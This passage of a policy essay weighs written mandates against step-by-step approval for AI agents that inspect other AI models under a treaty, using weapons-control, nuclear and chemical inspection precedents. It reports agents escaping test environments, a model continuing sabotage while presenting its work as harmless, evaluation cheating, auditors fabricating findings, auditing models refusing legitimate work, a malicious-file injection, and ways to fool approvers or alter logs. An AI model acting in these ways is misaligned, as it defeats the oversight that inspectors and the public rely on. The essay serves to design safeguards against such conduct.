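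All this depends on the computers actually being isolated. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests by AISI, a government evaluator, which changed its procedures as a result. In both incidents, the agents that escaped were the ones being tested, but an evaluation agent of similar ability could find the same gaps.

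Limits on where a system can operate fail differently for weapons and AI agents. A drone may cross its boundary because a sensor is faulty or jammed, but it does not search for a way out. A capable agent may search for one if getting out helps it finish its task. Barriers that contained last year's agents may therefore fail to contain newer ones.

The inspectorate would also need to examine the barrier, since it may stand on the inspected party's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that AI developers may be reluctant to show outsiders their isolation settings and access rules, even when the evaluators are on site, because revealing these details is a security risk. An inspectorate that agrees not to see them has to trust a barrier built by the party it is checking.

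### What makes an agent harder to control

An autonomous weapon can do little more than wait, move, strike or stop, but an evaluation agent can write and run new programs. Even with only ten commands to choose from at each of 20 steps, it could follow a hundred billion billion different sequences. A commander can treat all missiles over empty sea as one case, but an inspector cannot group these sequences that way, because two programs that differ by a single line may have very different effects. Limiting what any program can reach is therefore more practical than listing the programs the agent may write.

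Both weapons and evaluation agents can be deceived. An enemy can build decoys to attract a weapon, but an inspected party has much better opportunities to deceive an agent, because it made the model and may also own the computers. In AuditBench, the best tool let the agent find a planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from written descriptions. Most of the tool's advantage over plain chat disappeared when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A company with something to hide would presumably choose the training that is harder to audit.

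The tested model may also behave differently during a test without instruction from its owner. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 update, used 297 scenarios. Every tested model could reliably distinguish them from real use when asked. The institute again found no spontaneous sabotage, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. It also had models take over partway through sabotage that another model had begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases its reasoning showed sabotage while it presented its work as harmless. An evaluation agent that read only the finished work might well have missed these cases.

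Cheating by the tested model can make a measurement almost meaningless. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capabilities. METR (2026) had the same problem when estimating how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, beyond its test's reliable range, if it counted cheating as success. If a treaty set a 100-hour threshold, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether the model was legal. People have to make that choice before the agent starts, because anyone who makes it afterwards knows which side it favours.

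The agent may come from the inspected party. AISI used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to test four models, three of them Anthropic's, including Sonnet 4.5 itself. This is reasonable for research with a cooperative company, but an inspectorate that did the same would be letting a company supply the agent that tests its own models.

### The cost of limits that are too tight

Users of an autonomous weapon who are in doubt can tighten its limits, because a weapon that does not fire harms no civilian. A missile defence that does not fire may fail to protect someone, but the law on attacks never requires it to shoot. An inspectorate cannot assume that tighter limits on its AI agents are safer, because an agent that cannot look somewhere may report that it found nothing there.

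The detection rates in AuditBench give a rough idea of how much limiting an agent's tools weakens an inspection. Suppose that one in ten inspected models has a forbidden behaviour, and that the agent never raises a false alarm. If the agent detects 58.0% of violations, as it did with the best tool, a clean report lowers the chance that a model is in violation from 10% to 4.5%. If a mandate allows only plain chat and detection drops to 35.5%, a clean report lowers it only to 6.7%. Governments might still describe the model as inspected and cleared in either case.

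Some limits come from the agent's own training. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will carry out seriously harmful requests, reports that existing auditing models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to elicit the harm, so they underestimate the risk. Hall and Thompson had to leave two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, out of their comparison because both refused to label the transcripts, though they suspected that different wording would have avoided the refusals. An inspectorate has to discover such refusals before an inspection, or it may conclude that a system passed a test that the agent refused to carry out.

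Rewarding agents for finding problems creates the opposite error. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an auditor trained with simple rewards for alarming results or correct discoveries learned to fabricate alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by adding harmless models to the training, which were needed to keep false alarms rare. A state that faced sanctions over a fabricated finding would have good reason to stop cooperating.

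Both errors matter, so an agent that reaches a limit should report the test as incomplete, not negative. The limits on weapons include no such rule. The rule reduces the inspected party's incentive to ask for tight limits, because each request for secrecy could leave a visible gap in the result.

### Would a language-model agent be predictable enough?

Read literally, the ICRC's requirement that users can predict and explain a weapon's effects would also exclude agents that run on language models. But an agent's predictability depends on the task. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a small pilot in which agents carried out a fixed security evaluation of medical AI, including four methods of attack. Two of the three models each completed it perfectly in all 18 runs, and the third failed in 39% of its runs. An inspectorate could predict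 fairly well what the two reliable agents would do, though with some doubt, since an agent that fails one run in seven has about a 6% chance of completing 18 in a row.

Open-ended investigation is hard to predict. Anthropic's investigator agent started from the same position each time and found the hidden goal in about one attempt in eight. Nobody could have said beforehand which attempt would succeed or how.

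The ICRC's requirement exists because weapons apply force to people without their consent, often irreversibly. Testing a copy of a model applies no force, and the intermediate steps may harm nobody. Some unpredictability is even useful, because an inspected party that could foresee every question could train the model to answer exactly those.

For inspections, a better requirement would treat the agent's effects, steps and findings separately, though this is a proposal and not the ICRC's view. The inspectorate should be able to predict the agent's effects outside the test environment as confidently as a commander predicts a weapon's effects, because a leaked model cannot be taken back. It does not need to predict the agent's steps inside the test environment if those steps cannot affect anything outside it. To judge the findings, it needs the agent's error rates, measured on models with known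 faults, including faults that someone has tried hard to hide.

A wrong finding can also do great harm, for example if a government releases a dangerous model because an agent cleared it. But people make the release decision after the test and have time to check the evidence first, a protection that the victim of a wrongful strike does not have. The risk of such harm is a good reason to keep that decision with people, but it does not show that they must approve each question the agent asks.

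### Inspectors who already work within limits

Human inspectors also work within limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of a particular site. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reserves these inspections for inspectors specially designated for them. The head of the inspecting organisation gives them a mandate that turns the request into practical instructions. They bring approved equipment and must not interfere in the inspected state's internal affairs, as far as is consistent with that mandate. The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension.

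The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for "managed access", which lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

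These rules closely match most rows of the table. The restriction on samples is an especially useful example because it limits what leaves the site without stopping inspectors from looking for violations. An evaluation agent could similarly report whether a model crosses a threshold without sending out the model's answers.

The precedent has two weaknesses. First, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rules work against a state determined to cheat. Second, the mandate leaves some decisions to be made on site, where inspectors and their hosts negotiate how much access the team gets to particular places, with escorts present. People can do this for a few dozen rooms in 84 hours, but not for thousands of an agent's steps.

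AI evaluators already accept something like managed access. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Because METR's evaluators had seen the evidence, the redactions limited readers' ability to check the findings more than METR's ability to reach them. This arrangement would suit an inspectorate if member states trusted its staff. The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol would be unsuitable because OpenAI required review and approval of METR's report before publication.

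The International Atomic Energy Agency goes further in working without people on site. It leaves cameras, seals and radiation detectors in nuclear facilities to keep recording after inspectors leave, and some send their data to the agency. This has helped the agency cope with a growing workload on a limited budget. Evaluation agents are attractive mainly for the same reason. Unattended equipment still depends on the host's consent. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and the agency could no longer continuously track how many centrifuges the country was making.

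Chemical weapons inspectors can use discretion under escort, and cameras in nuclear plants run unattended but record only what is in front of them. An evaluation agent working under a mandate would choose its own next step without anyone approving it. Neither treaty offers a precedent for combining discretion with unattended operation, so the case for allowing it depends on how well an inspectorate can write and enforce limits on the agent.

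## Writing limits for an evaluation agent in place of step-by-step approval

No inspectorate has yet tried to control an AI agent by approving each step or by setting limits in advance in a mandate. Programmers have tried both with coding agents, which write software and run commands on a person's computer. Their experience suggests that approving each step stops far fewer bad actions than one would expect, and that limits set in advance help only if they actually determine what the agent may do.

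### How people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are for harmless commands that users should approve.

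In a more informative experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers to the check would hardly have helped, because they caught only six commands that it missed.

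Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so they presumably looked less hard than people guarding their employer's secrets would. But the stakes were the same throughout, so low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse.

Being careful in general does not seem to solve the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so warning inspectors may not help much.

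The request may also give the approver too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it approves all the code inside. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an evaluation agent might open a confidential file at step 40 and copy a sentence from it into a report at step 300. An approver who looks only at step 300 cannot tell where the sentence came from.

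Experienced users tend to give up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for problems, though they may also have been giving the agent harder work.

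### Twenty thousand approvals

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection consists of 50 test runs, the agent takes 400 actions in each, and one person spends 20 seconds approving each action. The 20,000 approvals would take about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. The approver would reach the fiftieth request within 17 minutes. If they then performed like the testers, they would miss 19 of every 20 dangerous steps for the rest of the three weeks.

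An agent makes far fewer requests for approval if it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment it needs permission to leave. Anthropic's sandbox cut requests in Claude Code by 84%. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, given in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval.

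| Actions that need approval | Approvals | Hours at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20,000 | 111 |
| 84% fewer, as with Anthropic's sandbox | 3,200 | 18 |
| 7.2%, as in OpenAI's snapshot | 1,440 | 8 |

These rates come from programming, where agents often need to fetch something from the internet, and the rates for an inspection could be quite different. In either case, the sandbox is now the main control on the agent, so where its boundary is set matters more than how well someone reviews the remaining requests.

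Both companies now also let a second model decide most of those requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, this reviewer refused seven of the 720, and the agent had to stop and ask a person in only three cases. An inspectorate could use such a reviewer as an extra safeguard, preferably one that the inspected party did not make, but should not rely on it alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small test in which the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

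### Rules that leave the decision open

The best evidence in favour of step approval comes from an experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the task required. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

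The people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and those who used rules blocked about 40%. The groups were not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. At first sight, this result counts against replacing step-by-step approval with a mandate.

But the participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they refused only 66 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules blocked 31 of 46. This does not prove that firm rules work better, because people who set them may be more cautious to begin with. But an "ask" rule is still a form of step-by-step approval, and perhaps a worse one, because people may feel that they have already taken precautions. A mandate that lets the agent use outside connections "with the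 inspector's approval where necessary" would have the same fault.

### Advance control directives

The closest model for such a mandate comes from weapons command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before they send out an autonomous system that will act too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to say which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

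The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that run at human speed. The simulations would slow down a defence against cyberattacks so that people could think about each decision, and speed up an underwater patrol to keep them alert. The commander would then sign the directive and be accountable for what the system does. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, how to recover a damaged machine, and what the system must log.

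An inspectorate should copy the rehearsal and the signature, for example by first running the agent on a harmless model and watching a few runs slowly, then having a named inspector sign the mandate. Devitt also notes that a patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had misleading or insufficient information. This is a serious problem for an inspectorate, because much of what it knows about the test computers may come from the company it is inspecting.

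The medical precedent also gives reason for caution. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed when the patient signed. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds. That reply is weaker for an agent that runs on a language model, because the agent may find a way of doing its task that nobody authorised or ruled out. But an inspectorate can stop the agent halfway and revise the mandate.

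### A model mandate

Suppose the inspectorate is about to test a company's new model under an agreement that bans releasing models that can help build a biological weapon. The mandate might read as follows.

1. Question: Can the model give an untrained person working help in any of the ten areas listed in the annex?
2. Model: The agent may test only the copy that both parties identified on the first day, with its safeguards and then without them.
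3. Tests and tools: The agent may question the model, write and run test programs, and use the tools named in the annex. It may not retrain the model.
4. Machines and network: The agent may use only the computers in the test room. Staff disconnect them from all outside networks before the agent starts.
5. Time and computing: The agent may carry out 50 runs of up to 400 actions each, within 72 hours and the computing budget in the annex. It pauses for a checkpoint every 12 hours.
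6. What may leave: Only a form leaves the site. For each area it states "found", "not found" or "incomplete".
7. Halting: The agent halts at once if it tries to reach another system or send anything out, and after three other refusals in a row. Unfinished areas count as incomplete.
8. Amendment: Either party may pause the agent. Only the chief inspector and the company's representative, acting together, may widen a limit.

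Each clause involves a choice that could reasonably have gone the other way.

#### Question, model and tests

A broad question, such as whether the model is dangerous, lets the agent follow unexpected leads. But nobody can say when the agent has answered it, and almost any file might be relevant. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond their task. A narrow question makes this easier to notice but may miss a serious problem that the drafters did not ask about. The question was too broad if two inspectors read the same results and answer it differently, and too narrow if the agent keeps finding serious problems that fit none of the ten areas.

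Naming one exact copy of the model makes clear what the result applies to. The parties can identify the copy by a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They could instead test whatever version the company is using, which is closer to what the public will get but may change during the inspection. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could obtain, while removing them shows what someone who stole the model could obtain. The clause has failed if the company releases a model with a different checksum a week later and nobody knows whether the result still applies.

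The mandate can list either the tests and tools it allows or those it forbids. A list of allowed tools is easier to enforce, but it may exclude a good test that the agent thinks of during the evaluation. A list of forbidden tools gives the agent more freedom but stops only what the drafters foresaw. The model mandate lists the allowed tools but lets the agent write any program, because the next clause limits what a program can access.

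Drafters should not rely too heavily on the list. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Broad categories of tools are also unreliable. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, a simulated ban on a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. A tool's entry was probably too loose if the agent does nearly all its work through that tool, and the list was too short if the agent keeps requesting the same missing tool.

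The ban on retraining is the most debatable part. Retraining can reveal an ability that a model has learned to conceal, but it can also create one that the model did not have, and the company would dispute the result.

#### Machines, time and computing

The drafters can cut the test environment off completely or permit a few outside addresses. Permitted addresses are convenient for software updates and for tools that run elsewhere. But Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file could instruct Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the sandbox let the upload through because the address was permitted. Anthropic now thinks of permitting an address as permitting everything that can be done through it.

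Complete isolation is therefore better for an inspection, although it takes more preparation. OpenAI does something similar with the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex. Setup software can use the network and passwords, but the passwords are removed before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. The limits have to cover files as well as the network, because an agent that can alter the wrong files may be able to restore its own network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains.

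The inspectorate should have every limit in force before the agent opens any of the company's files, because Claude Code had flaws that let code in a project run before the user had agreed to trust that project. Isolation can keep out the software that security staff use to watch a machine, so the inspectors have to build their own monitoring into the room. If staff have to reconnect the network in the middle of a run, they wrote this clause badly.

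A small budget of time and computing limits what a misbehaving agent can do and disrupts the company less, but a larger one gives the agent more chances to find something rare. The mandate limits actions as well as hours, so the agent cannot get more done by running many copies at once. If most runs reach the 400-action limit without a conclusion, the budget was too small. If the last 20 runs only repeat what earlier ones found, it was probably larger than necessary.

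#### Leaving, halting and amending

The inspectorate could let only the verdict leave the site, or also a summary of the evidence or complete transcripts. Transcripts would let other states check the result, but they might contain the company's secrets and, if the model is dangerous, instructions for making a weapon. The form avoids these risks because it has no space for free text, in which an agent could reveal a secret by accident. But other states then have to trust the inspectors who saw the evidence. The form should contain enough for the inspectorate to answer any reasonable question about its finding, but not enough for a competitor to learn how the company built the model.

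The makers of coding agents do not usually halt an agent the first time it is refused. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. Anthropic stops Claude Code after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Letting an agent continue is sensible when it has asked for a missing tool, but less so when it has tried to leave its permitted environment. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused an agent several times, saw it try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. The mandate therefore treats attempts to leave the environment more strictly than other refused actions.

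The company could exploit a strict rule by planting a file that provokes the agent into breaking it. So if the halts cluster in one of the ten areas, the inspectors should find out why before they blame the agent.

The model mandate lets either side stop the agent but requires both to agree to widen its limits, so a disagreement leaves the limits as they were. The inspectorate could react faster if it could amend the mandate alone, but the company would not know what it had agreed to. Requiring the company's consent for every change would let it block any follow-up it disliked. The inspectorate should record any refusal by the company, because a refusal can itself be a reason for suspicion. The parties signed the mandate too early if they have to amend it at every checkpoint, and the amendment procedure is too difficult if they never use it even though half the areas are incomplete.

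### What a person still has to decide

Even with a good mandate, four kinds of action need a person's decision:

- Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record.
- Anything that reaches a system outside the test room, including sending out the form.
- Any widening of the scope, whether to another model, another question or more time.
- The finding that the company has broken the agreement.

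The first three are rare enough for someone to consider each one properly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible. At that rate, 20,000 actions would include 160 irreversible ones, and a person could review them in a little over five hours at two minutes each. There should be far fewer in an isolated environment with backups of everything.

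Some programmers already divide the work this way. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write all his code without asking for approval, but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

The agent should not judge whether an action belongs on the list. In most of the cases that Anthropic's reviewer wrongly let through, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The room should therefore make the first two kinds of action physically impossible without a person, for instance by having no cable to the outside and no means of deleting the record.

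The finding of non-compliance is on the list because it may lead to sanctions, and a state that faces them is entitled to an explanation from someone who can be questioned and held responsible. Another reason is that agents fabricated findings in Rosu and Wang's experiments. A person should also sign a finding of compliance, since a government may rely on it to release a dangerous model.

### The cost in hours

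With the same invented inspection, suppose that the chief inspector needs two hours to read and approve the mandate. The six checkpoints take an hour each. Afterwards inspectors examine 300 of the 20,000 actions, chosen at random, at two minutes each, which takes ten hours. The total is 2 + 6 + 10 = 18 hours, about a sixth of the 111 hours for step approval. (How much a sample of 300 can prove is a separate matter.)

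If the approver takes two minutes to consider each action, step approval would take 667 hours, which makes the comparison even more favourable to written limits. But the 18 hours leave out negotiating the mandate, rehearsing and building the test room, which could easily take weeks the first time. Later inspections could reuse most of that work, and step approval also needs much of it unless the company is willing to run the agent on its ordinary network.

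The hours also go to decisions that people seem to make more attentively. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. They may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another design rather than because they saw a danger, but they must have read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists reviewing plans before execution, warning about irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent mid-task among the alternatives to simple approval.

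### The price of a narrow mandate

The drafters can estimate what it costs to leave areas out. Suppose that a violation is equally likely to be in any of the ten areas, and that the agent detects 90% of violations in the areas it tests. If the company persuades the inspectorate to leave out two areas, the agent will find

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or 72% of violations, down from 90%. A better agent can't make up for the missing areas. Even one that never missed anything would find only 80%, slightly less than the present agent would find with nine areas (81%).

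The real loss may be much greater, because the company took part in the negotiation and knows which areas are missing. If it has something to hide and can put it in one of those areas, the chance of detection falls to zero.

The inspectorate can avoid this without testing everything. The mandate could permit tests in all ten areas, and the inspectorate could pick eight at random and keep the choice secret until the tests begin. Wherever the violation is, the agent has an 80% chance of testing that area and, if it does, a 90% chance of finding the violation, so the company cannot reduce the chance of detection below 72%. The company would have to give access to all ten areas, which it may have wanted to avoid. If it refuses, the form should show the missing areas as incomplete.

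### When step approval is still the better choice

Step-by-step approval makes sense for short jobs. A person could approve 360 single actions in the two hours it takes to approve the mandate. Yan's participants considered only 18 actions and did fairly well. An agent that has to copy one file or repeat one disputed test does not need its own mandate.

Step-by-step approval also makes sense for a new kind of test. It isn't possible to write good limits for a procedure that no one has watched, and the drafters of a first mandate will overlook something. This justifies approving the first run step by step, but not all 50. At two minutes per action, approving a run of 400 actions takes a little over 13 hours, and the inspectors can then use what they learn to write the mandate.

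In the hardest case, the company does not believe the inspectorate's assurances that its secrets are safe, and may insist that one of its own employees approve every step. The inspectorate would be unwise to agree, since the employee could reject any question that came close to exposing a violation. The company would also get less protection than it expects if its employee approved requests as readily as most people do.

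If an inspector approved each step instead, the company could exploit the inspector's fatigue. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear out the people who approve an agent's actions. A company could fill its files with material that made the agent ask for hundreds of pointless permissions, then wait for the inspector to stop reading the requests.

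It is usually better to give a distrustful company control of the exits than to have it approve each step. Its staff can guard the door, check that no cable leads out and read the form before it leaves, while the inspectors decide what the agent asks the model. This does not help if the company believes the agent could defeat the isolation, but step approval would not help much either, because a capable agent could make the decisive step look harmless.

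Careful step-by-step approval is still possible if the parties are willing to pay for it. Ten experts could share the 667 hours and finish in less than two weeks, taking frequent breaks so that none approved too many requests in a row. That would be excessive for a routine inspection, but might be reasonable for a single disputed model if the result could lead to sanctions.

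## Checking that the limits held, and who answers if they did not

An inspectorate that relies on a written mandate sees little of the agent's run as it happens, so it has to check afterwards whether the agent stayed within its limits. This requires records that the agent cannot alter and that the inspected party also trusts. Inspectors can then replay tests, examine a random sample of actions and have a second team review the result. If the agent broke a limit, the inspectorate also has to work out who is responsible.

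### Records that the agent cannot alter

The usual record of an agent's run comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Such records can be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies that contained several commands and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps of this kind affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and every record looked complete.

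Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Three-person panels, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

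A hash chain does not guarantee that records are true either. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so a check can detect later edits. But when the researchers made a harness write false records from the start, its hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

The researchers solved most of this problem by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and comparing it with the first. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

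Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that some kind of independent evidence is necessary. In two inspections, the agent's log could list the same 20,000 actions, even though one log is complete and the other omits a file the agent sent out. Anyone who reads only the log, however carefully, must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "the agent stayed within its limits" would be wrong in the second.

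The inspectorate should place its own recorder between the agent and everything the agent can reach, on a machine the agent cannot use. This matters even more if the inspected party supplied the agent, since that party would also have written the agent's logging software.

Zhao would also have the parties decide beforehand exactly what they will check, which records would settle it, who writes those records and how to judge the result. Inspectors can check the claim "The agent sent nothing out of the test room between noon on Monday and noon on Thursday", but "The agent behaved properly" is too vague. The records can support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One confirmed breach contradicts it, but supporting it requires a record of the whole period. If the recorder fails for an hour, the claim is undecidable even if the agent's own log shows nothing wrong.

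### Joint custody

A company that kept the only records could delete evidence of a breach, and an inspectorate could invent one. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that seals agents' records with signatures and timestamps, but acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

Two parties that distrust each other can reduce this risk by sharing control. Before the run, each party examines the recorder and puts its own seal on it. At every checkpoint, each takes away a checksum of the ledger so far. If one party later changes an entry, the other's checksum will no longer match the ledger.

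The ledger should stay on site, in a safe that opens only with both parties' keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target, because it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data. The checksums that the parties take home reveal none of this.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a similar scheme for thousands of AI chips running for months. Devices vetted by both sides would intercept the data passing between the chips, and both sides would physically guard the computers that analyse it. They caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. A single test room should be easier to secure, but the company may own the building and could have all night to tamper with the equipment.

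Joint custody also cannot correct a mistake that both parties make. For example, if neither notices a second network socket behind a cabinet, the ledger will omit any traffic through it.

### Replaying tests and using a second team

Software can replay a recorded run using the model's stored answers. This tests whether the record is consistent, but even a perfect replay would not show that the stored answers were genuine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system replayed runs this way without calling a live model in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten runs that used tools finished, because the system could not yet supply the tools' stored responses.

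Inspectors can also ask the live model the questions again. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a similar check for computing centres, in which officials would rerun declared jobs to confirm that the operators described them truthfully.

An inspector can check an agent's finding better by repeating the test that produced it than by repeating the whole investigation. If the agent reports that the model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, the inspector can put the same question to the same copy of the model several times. Repeating the whole investigation is less informative because the agent may take a different route each time. Anthropic's investigator agent found a hidden goal in 13% of attempts. At that rate, five further attempts would all miss a true finding about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

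A second team should do this, because the people who wrote the mandate have a reason to overlook its faults. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, has internal committees independently review its evaluation of each state. The second team needs the ledger as well as the first team's report, since with the report alone it would be no better placed than the readers in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Preferably, it should also use an agent from a different developer, which is less likely to miss the same problems.

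### What a sample of 300 can prove

Inspectors cannot examine everything, so they check a random sample. In the example from the previous section, they look at 300 of the agent's 20,000 actions. Suppose they find no breach. If a share p of all actions were breaches, the chance that the sample would contain none is approximately

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is just under 1%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 20,000 is 200, so there could still be up to about 200 breaches even if the sample contains none.

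| Breaches among the 20,000 actions | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 200 | 95% |

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every breach they see. The IAEA treats selecting a defective item and identifying it as defective as separate steps. If inspectors recognised only half of the breaches in their sample, a clean result would be consistent with up to about 400 breaches instead of 200.

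A larger sample helps, but the time needed rises quickly. To lower the ceiling from 200 breaches to 20, inspectors would have to examine about 2,800 actions, which would take 93 hours at two minutes each. If there were only one breach, they would have to examine 19,000 actions to have a 95% chance of including it. That would take 633 hours, nearly as long as approving every step with the same care.

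The IAEA can rely more heavily on sampling because a state that takes a little nuclear material from each of many containers leaves many defects to find. Its sample sizes depend on the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb. Even so, the IAEA's common targets for the chance of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%, depending on the case.

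An agent may need only one action to send out a company's model, and the sample would have a 1.5% chance of including that action. So sampling cannot replace technically enforced limits, such as a room with no outside connection, which stops every attempt, including the first.

Sampling is more useful for limits that a machine cannot enforce, such as a rule that the agent ask only questions relevant to the inspection. If 1% of its questions were irrelevant, the agent wasted some time but probably did no harm. The inspectors should also read every refused action, since there are few and they are much more likely to reveal a problem. The random draw should happen after the run, and neither party should be able to influence it. For example, each could seal a number in an envelope beforehand, and the sum could determine which actions the inspectors read.

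### How limits fail

Limits can fail in four main ways, and sampling would reveal only some of them.

- Bad specification: the agent obeys the limit, but the limit does not do what its drafters intended. A cap of 50 runs achieves little if the agent can restart a run without the restart counting. Every sampled action would comply. A rehearsal in which someone deliberately looks for loopholes is more likely to expose the mistake.
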